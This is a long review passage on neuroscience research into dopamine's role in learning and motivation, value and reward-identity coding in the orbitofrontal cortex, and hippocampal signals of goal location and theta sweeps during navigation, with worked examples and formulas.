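Dopamine stimulation can give value to a cue in other circumstances. In 2018 Benjamin Saunders and colleagues paired a cue with stimulation alone, without food or another cue. When they stimulated dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area, rats came to approach the cue and would work to turn it on. When they stimulated dopamine neurons in the substantia nigra, the cue made rats move more vigorously but did not attract them.

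The first of these results seems to conflict with Sharpe and colleagues' finding that stimulation in the same area did not make a cue worth working for. The results may differ because their rats had another event to learn about. Each burst came at the start of a sound, as a natural error would, and strengthened the link between that sound and the cue before it. Sharpe and colleagues argue that bursts delivered in other arrangements may have effects that bursts do not normally have. They still have to explain how a cue becomes attractive when only stimulation follows it.

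Saunders and colleagues' results also show why "teaching" and "wanting" are compatible roles for dopamine. The cue had no special attraction for the rats before training, so what the dopamine bursts taught them must have included a desire to approach it. This learned approach resembles sign-tracking, which rats cannot learn when a drug blocks their dopamine receptors.

### An immediate effect on behaviour

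Dopamine may also affect a response at the moment it occurs. Hennig and colleagues examined this possibility in several existing datasets of recordings from mice that licked in anticipation of water. Even on the last day of training in one experiment, when the mice knew the odour well, they licked more on trials when the odour triggered a larger dopamine response. The average correlation across 14 mice was 0.33.

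A correlation like this could arise even if dopamine had no direct effect on licking. If a mouse smells the odour more clearly on some trials, the predicted value and the dopamine response might both be higher on those trials, and value alone might drive the licking. Simulations with this sensory noise produced a similar but weaker correlation. Hennig and colleagues therefore looked at spontaneous dopamine peaks between trials, when there was no odour to smell. Licking increased just after these peaks in most phases of the experiment, but not in the phase when a second odour signalled extra rewards, so dopamine does not seem to trigger licking automatically.

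The strongest evidence comes from an earlier experiment that silenced dopamine neurons during the cue on a random half of trials. The mice licked less on the silenced trials than on the others. Learning alone can't explain this difference. If silencing only lowered the cue's value gradually through learning, the mice would lick less on every trial, because they could not know in advance which trials would be silenced. Many similar experiments silence or stimulate the neurons on long runs of trials, which allows learning to build up and makes it impossible to separate dopamine's immediate effect on behavior from its effect through learning.

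In Hennig and colleagues' model, the same prediction error drives both learning and licking. The model also explains why stimulating dopamine neurons during a cue that never predicts water causes little licking. The error at the cue depends partly on the cue's learned value, which is close to zero, so stimulation adds to a very small signal. A model in which only value drives licking explains this result equally well, so the case for a direct effect on licking depends heavily on the experiment with random silencing, the only one of its kind that Hennig and colleagues know of.

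If that experiment is right, an account based only on learning is incomplete. Bakhurin and colleagues favour an account based only on performance, in which dopamine adjusts the force and direction of movement. That account is also incomplete, because it does not easily explain why Steinberg and colleagues' rats still responded to the lamp a day after their last stimulation.

The extra licking, however, could reflect a stronger desire for water, a stronger attraction to the odour or more vigorous movement, so the immediate effect is not necessarily "wanting". Hennig and colleagues know of no study of incentive salience in tasks that use odour cues like these. They suggest measuring how much mice sniff the odour, which could show whether a larger burst of dopamine makes the cue itself more attractive.

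## Reward identity and common value in the orbitofrontal cortex

Dopamine neurons respond in much the same way to a morsel of apple and a drop of juice. An animal choosing between the two has to tell them apart and compare their value. Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex carry information about both a reward's identity and its value. Neuroscientists disagree about which of these the region mainly represents, and some think it represents something broader, which is where the animal is in a task.

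### Putting two juices on one scale

In 2006 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad published recordings from monkeys that chose between two juices in varying amounts. Such choices reveal *subjective value*, which is how much a reward is worth to a particular animal. Suppose a monkey chooses one drop of juice A about as often as three drops of juice B. The two offers are then worth the same to that monkey. If value also rises in proportion to amount, a drop of A is worth 3 units and a drop of B is worth 1, so the experimenter can put any two offers on the same scale:

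| Offers | Value of A offer | Value of B offer | Usual choice | Value of chosen offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 drop of A or 2 of B | 3 | 2 | A | 3 |
| 1 drop of A or 6 of B | 3 | 6 | B | 6 |
| 2 drops of A or 5 of B | 6 | 5 | A | 6 |

*Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value* (Padoa-Schioppa and Cai, 2011) describes three types of neuron in these recordings. *Offer value* neurons responded according to the value of one of the juices, whether or not the monkey chose it. *Chosen value* neurons responded according to the value of whatever the monkey chose, so in this example they would respond equally to six drops of B and two drops of A. *Chosen juice* neurons indicated only which juice the monkey chose. These variables explained the recordings better than many alternatives, including the total value of the two offers and the difference in their values.

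Only the chosen value neurons encode value in a *common currency*, a single scale for different kinds of reward. An offer value neuron encodes the value of one particular juice, and a chosen juice neuron encodes which juice the animal chose but not how much of it. The experiment best known as evidence that the orbitofrontal cortex encodes value therefore also found information about reward identity there.

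The neurons responded in the same way whether a juice was on the left or the right, and whichever way the monkey had to move its eyes to get it. They encoded the values of the juices rather than the values of actions, which other researchers have looked for in the striatum. Later experiments found that the activity of neurons in the region also varied with delay, probability and effort. In one experiment, male monkeys gave up some juice to look at pictures of females' hindquarters, and the neurons' activity tracked the value implied by that trade.

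The response to one juice also stayed the same when the alternative changed. Harvard Gazette's *Transitivity the orbitofrontal cortex and neuroeconomics* (2007) compares this to valuing steak equally whether the menu also offers salmon or lobster. Choices based on such values are *transitive*, meaning that if an animal prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. People with orbitofrontal damage break this rule more often than healthy people, although the damage is usually too large to show which part of the region matters.

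The neurons adapt their scale to the range of values on offer. If offers are worth between 0 and 3 units, a neuron might reach its highest firing rate at 3. After it adapts to offers of up to 6, it reaches the same rate at 6 and responds only moderately to 3. Full adaptation seems to take at least 10 to 20 trials. A probe trained on one range of offers could therefore decode value incorrectly when the range changes, even though the neurons still encode it.

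### Learning when only the flavour changes

A pure value code cannot register a switch between two rewards of equal worth. Michael McDannald and colleagues used this to separate value from identity in a blocking experiment. Rats learned that one light predicted three banana pellets and another predicted one grape pellet. They could tell the flavours apart but liked them equally. The experimenters then added a new sound to each light and gave three grape pellets after each light-sound pair.

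For the first pair, the flavour changed but the value error was 3 − 3 = 0, so a rat that tracked only value should not have learned about the sound. For the second pair, the value error was 3 − 1 = 2. Healthy rats learned about both sounds. Rats with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex learned about the sound that came with extra pellets, but not the one that came with a new flavour. Rats with damage to the ventral striatum learned about neither.

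The result for flavour is less certain than the result for amount. Among the 30 healthy rats, learning from the change of flavour was significant only in the 8 that had not responded more to a light that signalled three pellets than to a light that signalled one. Rats that pay attention to how much food is coming may pay less attention to what kind it is.

Orbitofrontal neurons can also respond to a cue for a change of flavour. In *Orbitofrontal neurons acquire responses to ‘valueless’ Pavlovian cues during unblocking*, six rats smelled a new odour before their usual chocolate milk changed to vanilla, or the reverse, and neurons began to respond to that odour. However, many neurons in that experiment also responded to an odour that simply meant more milk, as Lopatina, McDannald and colleagues (2015) point out in *Lateral orbitofrontal neurons acquire responses to upshifted, downshifted, or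 blocked cues*. They tested cues for more reward, less reward and the same amount, and neurons came to respond specifically to one of the three. If a neuron represents value in general, its responses should instead rank all three cues by the amount of reward they predict.

Dopamine may help with this kind of learning, because some dopamine signals reflect errors in predicting events that have no value. But a new response to a cue does not show that the animal uses the expected flavour to choose.

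### Expected odours and choices in people

Earlier research in people and animals had found that the lateral (outer) part of the orbitofrontal cortex represents which reward a cue predicts. In *Identity-specific reward expectations in orbitofrontal cortex guide goal-directed choices*, Witkowski, Henein and colleagues (2026) tested whether these expectations influence what people choose. Thirty hungry participants, who had fasted for 12 hours on average, each received two food odours as rewards, such as orange and popcorn. The experimenters picked odours that the participant could tell apart and found about equally pleasant.

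On the first day, the participants learned in a brain scanner that two abstract symbols predicted one odour and two others predicted a second odour. They then played a game with six planets, three for each odour. In each round they chose between two planets and searched the chosen one for 1.5 seconds. Each spot they searched had a 60% chance of containing a reward, and finding at least one reward earned them that planet's odour.

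In the test on the second day, two of the symbols appeared before the planets, and participants received no odours until the end of each block. When both symbols predicted the same odour, people tended to choose the planet that offered it. When the symbols predicted different odours, choices were close to even, with 46.7% for the first odour. Each planet could appear on either side of the screen, so a symbol could not simply have triggered a learned button press.

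To measure expectations, Witkowski and colleagues took the patterns of brain activity that each odour's symbols had evoked on the first day and looked for them during the test. When both symbols predicted the same odour, activity in the left lateral orbitofrontal cortex resembled that odour's pattern more than the other's. The result held when the comparison used two different symbols for the same odour, so the symbols' appearance does not explain it. Differences in pleasantness did not explain it either.

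When the symbols disagreed, participants tended to go on to choose the odour with the stronger pattern (p = 0.009). This is the study's most important result, but it depends somewhat on which part of the region the analysis includes. When the experimenters selected the area for each participant using only the other participants' data, the p-value rose to 0.054. The version of the analysis that compared different symbols remained significant (p = 0.038).

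The nucleus accumbens seemed to affect how strongly an expectation influenced the choice. People whose accumbens responded more to the symbols were also more influenced by them when choosing. When accumbens activity was high, a stronger expectation of an odour went with a stronger activity pattern for the matching button press in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, an area on the inner surface of the frontal lobe. This relation was absent on trials with low accumbens activity.

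The task is a version of specific Pavlovian-instrumental transfer, in which cues have sometimes led rats to seek a food they no longer wanted. Witkowski and colleagues call the choices goal-directed, but they did not test this by making either odour undesirable.

Other imaging evidence suggests that specific and general codes coexist. In *Modality-specific and modality-general representations of subjective value in frontal cortex* (Dang, Antono and colleagues, 2024), people chose between tones, between colours, or between a tone and a colour, according to how often each had recently earned money. Activity in the lateral and rear orbitofrontal cortex reflected value separately for sounds and for images, while activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, near the midline, reflected value for both. Because the reward was always money, the separate codes were for different kinds of cue, not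 different kinds of reward.

### Damage, inactivation and stimulation

In 1999 Michela Gallagher and colleagues reported that rats with orbitofrontal damage fail a devaluation test. *Orbitofrontal Cortex as a Cognitive Map of Task Space* (Wilson, Takahashi and colleagues, 2014) describes a later experiment of the same kind. Rats learned that a light predicted food, and the experimenters then paired the food with illness. When the light came on afterwards, healthy rats spent less time at the food cup than rats whose illness had been unconnected with the food. Rats with orbitofrontal damage showed no such reduction. The paper also cites a conflicting result from Sean Ostlund and Bernard Balleine, so rats with this damage may not fail every version of the test.

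Monkeys with damage to the central orbitofrontal cortex also keep choosing a food they have just filled up on. According to Padoa-Schioppa and Cai, these monkeys still have normal food preferences, become full and can learn to tell rewarded objects from unrewarded ones. They seem to have trouble applying a food's new value when they make a choice.

That involves at least two steps, which Elisabeth Murray and colleagues separated by inactivating parts of the region at different times (summarised in Barack, 2025, *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology*). Inactivating the rear part before monkeys filled up on a food impaired their later choices, but inactivating it after the meal did not. Inactivating the front part impaired choices only when it was done after the meal. The rear part may therefore update a food's value, and the front part may retrieve it when the animal chooses. *Orbital frontal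 cortex updates state-induced value change for decision-making* supports the region's role in updating. Orbitofrontal neurons had to be active while animals experienced a reward's new value, whether higher or lower, for that value to guide their later actions.

Evidence about choices between familiar rewards is less consistent. Matthew Gardner and colleagues reported that some economic choices in rats survive inactivation of the orbitofrontal cortex. But Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020) found in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* that silencing the lateral orbital area with light severely disrupted choices between juices. The relative value the mice placed on the juices shifted erratically, and their choices became more variable. The area contained the same three types of neuron as in monkeys, but in mice they were tied to locations.

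*Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice* (Miller, Botvinick and colleagues, 2022) suggests one reason why choices can survive without the region's values. If those values are used for learning, an animal could lose them and still make a well-practised choice, but fail to adjust when a reward's value changes. Padoa-Schioppa, however, argues that the values used for choice need not be related to those used for learning. In the juice experiments, the activity of the monkeys' neurons still varied with value after the monkeys had finished learning.

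Electrical stimulation provides better evidence that these values affect choices, at least in monkeys. In *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices*, Ballesta, Shi and colleagues (2020) found that a weak current increased the value of individual offers and biased choices in a predictable direction. A strong current disrupted both the valuation of offers and the comparison between them, which made choices more variable.

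Suppose again that one drop of A is worth 3 units and two drops of B are worth 2. If a current adds 1.5 units to the B offer, B is worth 3.5 and the monkey should now choose it. If the current only adds noise, the monkey should choose less consistently without reliably favouring either juice. General disruption could explain the effect of the strong current, but it does not easily explain a predictable bias.

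*Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* reports that weak stimulation of the region disrupted the comparison between offers without changing their values. The region therefore seems to take part in choosing as well as valuing. These experiments would be hard to explain if the region represented only which juice was available.

### A map of the task

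Wilson and colleagues propose that the orbitofrontal cortex signals to the rest of the brain which *state* of a task the animal is in. Neurons elsewhere use this signal to learn a value for each state. The signal matters most when two states look identical and the animal has to distinguish them by memory.

Their clearest example is a task in which the reward is always at the option the monkey did not choose last time. With a five-second delay between trials, healthy monkeys chose correctly about 90% of the time, while monkeys with orbitofrontal damage were still at chance after 2,000 trials. Monkeys with orbitofrontal damage could learn to alternate in another experiment that did not have this delay.

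A healthy monkey can use two states, "last chose A" and "last chose B", and learn the best choice in each. If damage merges these states, a monkey that chooses at random is rewarded half the time for either option, so both options have a value of 0.5. The monkey can still learn values, but it cannot learn separate values for situations it treats as the same.

The theory explains devaluation by proposing that the region also represents imagined states. In Wilson and colleagues' simulation of the light experiment, the value of the light combines a model-based part, V_MB, with a stored part, V_MF:

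V(light) = 0.2 × V_MB(light) + 0.8 × V_MF(light)

Suppose the light has a stored value of 1 and illness has lowered the food's value to −1. The animal expects food after the light with a probability of 0.9, so the model-based value is 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9. With a weight of 0.2 on the model-based value and 0.8 on the stored value, the combined value is 0.2 × (−0.9) + 0.8 × 1 = 0.62, which is lower than before the illness. To simulate damage, the modellers gave the model-based value no weight, which left the combined value at 1. This reproduces the rats' behaviour, but the modellers removed planning directly, so the simulation does not test whether losing the map would remove it.

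Recordings from dopamine neurons are a more demanding test of whether the orbitofrontal cortex supplies expected value. Rats with orbitofrontal damage on one side of the brain collected juice from two wells, and the delays and amounts at the wells changed after each block of 60 trials. Dopamine responses to the juice fell with practice after most changes. If the region supplied expected value, the rats should not have been able to predict rewards, and the responses should have stayed high throughout each block.

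The responses did not fall when the wells simply swapped a short delay for a long one. This fits a brain that cannot tell the two wells apart once the rat is waiting at one. To such a brain, nothing had changed on average, because half of the rewards came early both before and after the swap. When the average amount of juice rose, however, the reward was surprising at first and became predictable later. The responses also fell after a swap between small and large rewards, which does not fit this explanation because the average should have stayed the same. Wilson and colleagues attribute this to an occasional third drop that the experimenters gave to keep the rats interested, but nobody had recorded exactly when they gave it.

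The experiment shows that the region is not the only source of expected value, though it could still be one of several. Silencing part of the accumbens, for example, also disrupts the expectation that dopamine neurons use.

Orbitofrontal responses change with the structure of the task, which would not be expected if the neurons used a fixed code for odours or rewards. When the identity of an odour indicated whether a response would be rewarded, about 77% of the recorded neurons in rats responded selectively to particular odours. In another task, where the rats had to notice whether an odour matched the previous one, only 15% of neurons were selective for particular odours, while 63% distinguished matches from mismatches.

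Later lesion studies have weakened the theory. It originally relied heavily on *reversal learning*, in which the rewarded and unrewarded options swap places. Animals with orbitofrontal damage were slow to adjust, as expected if they treated both arrangements as one state. But Barack reports that more recent lesion studies found no such deficit. Mark Baxter and colleagues also gave monkeys a task that required them to choose one type of image four times in a row and then switch to another type, with no cue to remind them which strategy applied. Monkeys with extensive orbitofrontal damage did as well as healthy ones, so their brains could still represent a hidden state. The hippocampus and the anterior cingulate cortex also represent task states.

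### Comparing one attribute at a time

A monkey might also choose without first working out each option's overall value. In *Orbitofrontal cortex computes gaze-dependent comparisons between attributes rather than integrated values*, Perkins and Rich (2025) offered two monkeys drinks that differed in sweetness and probability of delivery. A separate bar on the screen showed each attribute, so the experimenters could track which one the monkey was looking at.

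Suppose one drink has a sweetness of 4 and a probability level of 2, the other has a sweetness of 2 and a probability level of 5, and the monkey gives both attributes equal weight. Comparing the totals gives (4 + 2) − (2 + 5) = −1. Comparing sweetness with sweetness and probability with probability gives (4 − 2) + (2 − 5) = −1. Either way, the monkey should choose the second drink, so its choice alone does not show which comparison it made.

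Perkins and Rich distinguished the methods by changing what the bars meant. A bar's colour determined whether taller meant better or worse. The monkeys made more mistakes when the two sweetness bars followed opposite rules and so did the two probability bars. Opposite rules for the sweetness and probability bars within each drink did not increase mistakes. The monkeys' eyes also moved most often between bars showing the same attribute.

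Of the 322 neurons recorded, only about 10% at any moment tracked both attributes of the chosen drink, as a neuron encoding overall value would. Between 20% and 30% tracked a single attribute. After the monkey looked at a bar, many neurons fired more if the attribute it showed was good and less if the same attribute of the other drink was good. This pattern reversed about 200 milliseconds after the monkey looked at the other drink's bar. Perkins and Rich found no similar evidence that neurons compared the drinks' overall values.

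This challenges the idea that orbitofrontal neurons always combine all of an option's attributes before comparing it with another. But separate bars may encourage monkeys to compare attributes, whereas a choice between two amounts of juice gives them less reason to. At any moment, no more than 10% of neurons tracked a given attribute in a way that depended on where the monkey was looking, though the pattern held across the recorded population and in both monkeys. The experiment also did not manipulate the neurons to test whether the comparisons affected the choice.

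### Whether choices need a common currency

*The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* (Sripada, 2026) defends the idea of a single scale of value against several recent criticisms. One argument is that a single scale is more efficient. An animal that chooses among ten kinds of reward needs only ten values, but it would need 45 exchange rates to compare every pair directly. If one food spoils, only one value has to change instead of nine exchange rates. Brain imaging provides further evidence, since activity in the ventral striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex increases with the value of food, money, attractive faces and many other goods, and predicts how people trade them off.

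The critics include Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv, who is also a proponent of the task map. They point out that some reinforcement learning algorithms adjust the probability of each action directly. An agent that has learned to play rock, paper and scissors each a third of the time does not need to know the value of any of them. Sripada replies that such an agent still learns from its total reward, which is a common scale even if the agent doesn't consult it when it acts.

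This reply keeps the idea of a common currency but applies it to learning instead of choosing. That makes the idea harder to test with recordings, since the absence of a common scale in neurons during a choice would no longer count against it. Sripada accepts that the idea could be false in particular domains, for example if fixed rules or simple rankings explain how people choose there.

Perkins and Rich's results conflict with Sripada's position less than they first appear to. The monkeys compared sweetness with sweetness and probability with probability, but they still had to weigh an advantage in one against a disadvantage in the other, and a weighted sum described their choices well. Sripada counts models that add up such comparisons as support for a common currency. The brain could compute this sum outside the orbitofrontal cortex, perhaps in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex.

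### What each account fails to explain

Each of the three accounts of the orbitofrontal cortex conflicts with some of the evidence when it stands alone:

| If the region represents only | Findings that remain unexplained |
|---|---|
| Value | Damage stops rats learning from a change of flavour at equal value. Neurons distinguish matching from mismatching odours. |
| Identity | Chosen value neurons respond equally to different juices of equal worth. Weak stimulation changes the value of an offer. |
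| The state of the task | Monkeys with extensive damage can still follow a hidden strategy. Neurons follow graded value and switch between attributes as the eyes move. |

The accounts are easier to defend together. Supporters of the task map already allow value to be one feature of a state, and Padoa-Schioppa and Cai include the identity of goods in their theory of value. Barack describes a proposal by Eric Knudsen and Joni Wallis that the central orbitofrontal cortex sets or updates the values of states that other regions also represent. This would explain why monkeys with damage to the region can follow a hidden strategy but fail to adjust their choices when they are full. The proposal is less able to explain why stimulating the region changes choices between familiar juices, whose values should no longer need updating.

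## Neurons that signal the goal's location during navigation

When an animal has chosen a reward that is out of sight, its brain needs some record of where the reward is to guide the animal there. Neurons that fire near the reward or on the way to it could provide that record. But at a reward site the animal also slows down, starts to lick and expects food, and it has eaten there before. A neuron that responds to any of these could be mistaken for one that signals the goal's location.

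Past rewards also change the brain's map of an area. Each *place cell* in the hippocampus fires when the animal is in a particular location, called the cell's place field. *Place field assembly distribution encodes preferred locations* reports that place fields cluster towards rewarded locations, and that controlling the ventral tegmental area with light changes where they cluster. Value could also explain the clustering. *Memory consolidation from a reinforcement learning perspective* reports that value signals in CA1, an output region of the hippocampus, are about as strong as those in the orbitofrontal cortex and striatum.

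To identify a goal signal, experimenters have to separate the goal from the things that usually accompany it:

| What the neuron might respond to | How to test it |
|---|---|
| The sight, sound or smell of the goal | Hide the goal |
| Nearby landmarks | Move the goal without changing the surroundings |
| Slowing down or licking | Compare moments when the animal does the same elsewhere |
| The direction of the body or head | Have the animal move and face away from the goal |
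| Past rewards | Compare the old site with the new one after a move |
| Value | Offer equal rewards at different sites, or change the amount at one site |

Few experiments do all of this. Value is especially hard to rule out because the goal is usually also the most valuable place in the room.

### Cells that follow a reward when it moves

In *A dedicated population for reward coding in the hippocampus*, Gauthier and Tank (2018) trained mice to run along a virtual track with distinctive walls. Water arrived 366 cm along the track in some blocks of trials and at 166 cm in others. They recorded from CA1 and the neighbouring subiculum using a protein that glows when a neuron is active. Among the cells with a place field in both conditions, most either kept it or moved it to an apparently random location, but 4.2% (0.8% of all recorded cells) fired near the water wherever it was.

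About a third of these reward cells fired before the water arrived at both sites, so they were not responding to its delivery. They were not simply responding to slowing or licking either:

- Some became active one or two seconds before the mouse slowed down.
- When mice paused elsewhere on the track, the cells stayed at their baseline activity.
- After the water arrived, licking more than quadrupled but the cells' activity fell by almost half.
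- Mice sometimes slowed and licked at the site that was not currently rewarded. In one session, the cells were less than half as active there as before the correct site, although the mouse's speed was almost identical.

The last comparison does not fully rule out reward expectation, because a mouse may have been less confident at the wrong site. Gauthier and Tank also did not vary the amount of water, so the cells could signal that something valuable is close.

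When other mice switched between two virtual tracks, the reward cells on one track were also reward cells on the other if they had a field on both. Gauthier and Tank therefore proposed that the hippocampus has a dedicated group of cells for reward. Later results suggest a less fixed arrangement. *Different encoding of reward location in dorsal and intermediate hippocampus* found that the same cells in intermediate CA1 fired ahead of several reward sites, but in dorsal CA1 the active cells changed with the site.

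Cells that fire only near a reward cannot guide an animal from far away. Sosa, Plitt and Giocomo (2025), in *A flexible hippocampal population code for experience relative to reward*, looked for signals further from the reward by moving a hidden reward zone along a 450 cm virtual track. On average, 16% of place cells continued to fire at roughly the same position relative to the reward when it moved, including some whose fields were more than 50 cm away. Other cells continued to fire at the same place on the track. A decoder using the first group could estimate the mouse's position relative to the reward from about a metre before the reward zone to a metre and a half beyond it. This signal indicates the stage of the journey, but the mouse never has to choose a direction on a one-way track.

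Inhibitory neurons can also signal an upcoming reward site. Yuan, Cazala and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive goal coding by dentate gyrus somatostatin-expressing interneurons in male mice*, recorded from one type of inhibitory neuron in the dentate gyrus, an input region of the hippocampus, as mice ran around a circular virtual track with two fixed reward sites. In mice that had learned to lick in anticipation, the neurons' activity typically peaked about 0.1 seconds before the reward, compared with about 1.2 seconds after it in mice that had not. When the experimenters moved the rewards, the trained mice's neurons continued to become active ahead of the old sites for only a few laps, and at the new sites they responded after the reward arrived.

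Licking explained part of this activity, even when the analysis covered only the three seconds before the reward. The neurons also fired before both rewards, so they may signal that a reward is imminent rather than where it is. They seem to help mice abandon an old goal. After the rewards moved, four control mice gradually stopped licking at the old sites, while five mice given a drug that silenced these neurons were still licking there the next day.

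### Direction and distance in flying bats

A signal that guides an animal from a distance has to indicate which way the goal is. Sarel, Finkelstein and colleagues (2017), in *Vectorial representation of spatial goals in the hippocampus of bats*, found such signals in three Egyptian fruit bats. The bats flew looping routes around a room with one landing site, where they could eat and rest. Of 309 CA1 neurons, 58 responded to the angle between the bat's heading and the direction of the landing site. One neuron might fire most when the bat flew straight towards the site, and another when the site was to the bat's left. Eighteen of the 58 responded to neither the bat's location nor its compass direction.

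Sarel and colleagues then put the landing site behind a curtain that blocked sight, smell and echolocation. While the bat could not see the site, 43 of 158 neurons still responded to its direction, so the signal depended on memory. When the experimenters moved the site to the middle of the room, 27 of the 43 stopped responding to the old location, so most of these neurons followed the current goal rather than a fixed point in the room. A few took 10 to 15 minutes to stop, perhaps because the bat still remembered the old site.

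In another test, Sarel and colleagues found 49 neurons that responded to the remaining flight distance. More than half fired most strongly within the last two metres, and the researchers acknowledge that these could signal an imminent reward. Almost half fired most strongly farther away, some at ten metres. Value does not easily explain these neurons, because a value signal should keep rising until the bat lands, but their firing peaked earlier and then fell.

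Human brain imaging also suggests the hippocampus tracks distance only when a person is navigating to a goal. In *Hippocampal and Retrosplenial Goal Distance Coding After Long-term Consolidation*, hippocampal activity varied with distance to the goal while people navigated a recently learned area, but not while they travelled along control routes.

### The Honeycomb maze

Rats usually turn towards a goal and run straight to it, which makes the goal's direction hard to distinguish from the direction of the head or body. The Honeycomb maze prevents these direct runs. It has 61 hexagonal platforms that the experimenters can raise and lower individually. The rat waits on one raised platform for about ten seconds, often turning on the spot, until two neighbouring platforms rise. It steps onto one of them, the others drop, and the process repeats until the rat reaches an unmarked goal platform.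 The experimenters choose the pairs partly at random, so the rat often has to move sideways or away from the goal.

Ormond and O'Keefe (2022), in *Hippocampal place cells have goal-oriented vector fields during navigation*, recorded 456 place cells in five rats on this maze. For 142 of the cells, firing within the place field also depended on which way the rat faced relative to a particular point in the room, which Ormond and O'Keefe call a *convergence sink*. The sinks were scattered across and beyond the maze, but in four of the five rats they were densest around the goal. After the goal moved, the sinks were closer to the new goal than to the old one. When the same rats foraged for scattered food, fewer cells had sinks, and the sinks no longer clustered around the goal.

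A rat could use this signal to find its way by turning on the spot and noticing which direction produced the most firing. During the wait before a wrong choice, the cells fired less when the rat faced the goal.

### Decoding theta sweeps

Hippocampal activity rises and falls 6 to 12 times a second in a pattern called the theta rhythm. Within a single cycle, place cells often fire in a sequence called a *theta sweep*, which starts with cells for places at or just behind the animal and ends with cells for places further ahead. *Hippocampal theta sweeps indicate goal direction during navigation* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) analysed the recordings from the same five rats to find out where the sweeps pointed.

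The decoding had four steps. First, Yu and colleagues divided the maze into squares of about 5 cm and calculated each place cell's average firing rate in each square. Second, they divided every theta cycle into overlapping windows of 14 to 28 milliseconds. Third, they found the location that best explained the spikes in each window. The probability of location x is proportional to

∏ [Δt × fᵢ(x)]^nᵢ × exp[−Δt × Σ fᵢ(x)]

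Here fᵢ(x) is cell i's average firing rate at x, nᵢ is the number of spikes it fired, and Δt is the length of the window. The product (∏) and sum (Σ) run over all cells. The formula assumes that the cells fire independently and that all locations are equally likely beforehand.

Suppose cell A fires 20 times a second at the rat's platform and 5 times a second nearer the goal, and cell B does the opposite. In a 20-millisecond window, each cell fires an average of 0.4 spikes at its preferred location and 0.1 at the other. If cell B fires once and cell A doesn't fire, the scores are 0.1 × e^(−0.5) for the rat's platform and 0.4 × e^(−0.5) for the location nearer the goal. The location nearer the goal is therefore four times as likely, even though the rat is still on its platform.

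Fourth, Yu and colleagues took the longest outward-moving run of decoded locations in each cycle and drew an arrow from its first location to its last. They compared this arrow with the directions of the goal, the rat's movement and its head. To measure how closely N sweeps agreed, they used

R = (1/N) × √[(Σ cos θᵢ)² + (Σ sin θᵢ)²]

where θᵢ is the angle between sweep i and the direction being tested. Two sweeps at 30° to either side of the goal give R = 0.87, and two in opposite directions give zero. R would also be high if all the sweeps missed the goal by the same angle, but in these data the average angle was usually close to zero.

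Across 137,651 sweeps, their directions clustered most strongly around the goal, moderately around the direction of movement and weakly around head direction. When a rat moved away from the goal, its sweeps tended to run backwards, over places it had just left. Sweeps were longer when the goal was further away. The place cells as a group did not over-represent the goal's location, so a surplus of cells there does not explain the result.

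After the goal moved, the sweeps of four rats pointed more towards the new goal than the old one. Yu and colleagues left out the fifth rat because it kept returning to the old goal. That rat's sweeps could have helped show whether sweeps point to the place a rat is pursuing or to the place where the food is now.

The result also held in a second dataset, from four rats that alternated between running to a fixed home well and searching for food at random wells. Sweeps pointed towards the home well more strongly when the rats were heading there. However, a 2022 paper by Brad Pfeiffer reported that rats learned a goal's location without developing goal-oriented theta sequences.

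### A model with a goal input

Yu and colleagues extended an existing *attractor network*, a simulated network whose connections keep activity in one cluster, or "bump". The model has a ring of cells that each prefer one compass direction, and a sheet of place cells. Cells with similar preferences excite one another, while inhibition across the network prevents a second bump. Cells become less responsive after firing, which pushes the bump onwards, and the theta rhythm makes this movement repeat in every cycle. The bump on the ring determines which way the bump on the sheet moves.

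Without a goal, the model's sweeps alternate to the left and right of the rat's path, as they do in real rats that are foraging. To produce goal-directed sweeps, the modellers gave each direction cell an extra input:

I = A × exp[−(ψ − φ)² / 4γ²]

ψ (psi) is the cell's preferred direction, φ (phi) is the direction of the goal, A is the strength of the input, and γ (gamma) is its width. (This γ has nothing to do with the discount factor.) If A is 1 and γ is 30°, a cell that prefers the goal's direction receives an input of 1, while a cell that prefers a direction 60° away receives e^(−1), or 0.37. This pulls the bump on the ring, and with it the sweep, towards the goal.

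The modellers supply the goal's direction, so the model does not explain how the brain remembers it. Yu and colleagues suggest that the signal could come from the retrosplenial cortex, an area at the back of the brain, or from the medial prefrontal cortex. The model also makes predictions that the modellers did not build in. Normally, a place cell fires earlier and earlier in the theta cycle as the rat crosses its place field. The model predicts the reverse when the rat is moving away from the goal, and the recordings showed this, although the effect was weak. Many of the simulated place cells also developed convergence sinks near the goal, so the same mechanism might explain Ormond and O'Keefe's results.

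### Do the sweeps guide the rat's choices?

Yu and colleagues compared sweeps before correct and incorrect choices, using the last five seconds of the wait, when the rat did not yet know which platforms would rise. They corrected for distance because rats made more mistakes far from the goal, where sweeps also tended to be better aligned with it. After this correction, sweeps were better aligned with the goal before correct choices than before incorrect ones (p = 0.031, or p = 0.014 when the two sets of trials were matched for distance). The evidence is modest because these were one-sided tests on five rats.

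The sweeps did not predict which way the rat would next face or move, so they are unlikely to be plans for the next movement. A rat that doesn't yet know its options can still benefit from knowing where the goal is. However, the link between sweeps and correct choices does not show that sweeps cause those choices. A rat that is more attentive or remembers the goal better might have better-aligned sweeps and also choose better, even if no other brain region uses the sweeps. The rat's behaviour during the wait might also contribute to the link. Yu and colleagues found no significant difference in behaviour before correct and incorrect choices, but Ormond and O'Keefe, who analysed slightly different periods in the same rats, found that the rats faced away from the goal more before errors.

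Sweeps may also point to whatever has the rat's attention. In *Adaptive modulation of theta sweeps in the brain's navigation circuit*, Vollan, Schellenberger and colleagues studied how sweeps adapt to what a rat is doing. In one experiment, rats chased a piece of food that the experimenters jerked around on a fishing rod (Norwegian SciTech News, *The Brain's Searchlight*, 2026). According to The Transmitter's *New findings begin to resolve theta sweep debate*, the sweeps narrowed towards the food even when the rat could not reach it. If the rat lost track of the food, the sweeps turned towards it before the rat did.

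The goal in the Honeycomb maze is unmarked, so the sweeps could reflect attention to a remembered place but not to something visible. Yu and colleagues also cite experiments in which sweeps represented places that animals were trying to avoid, which fits attention better than pursuit. Separating these two explanations would require an experiment in which a rat attends to one place while heading for another.

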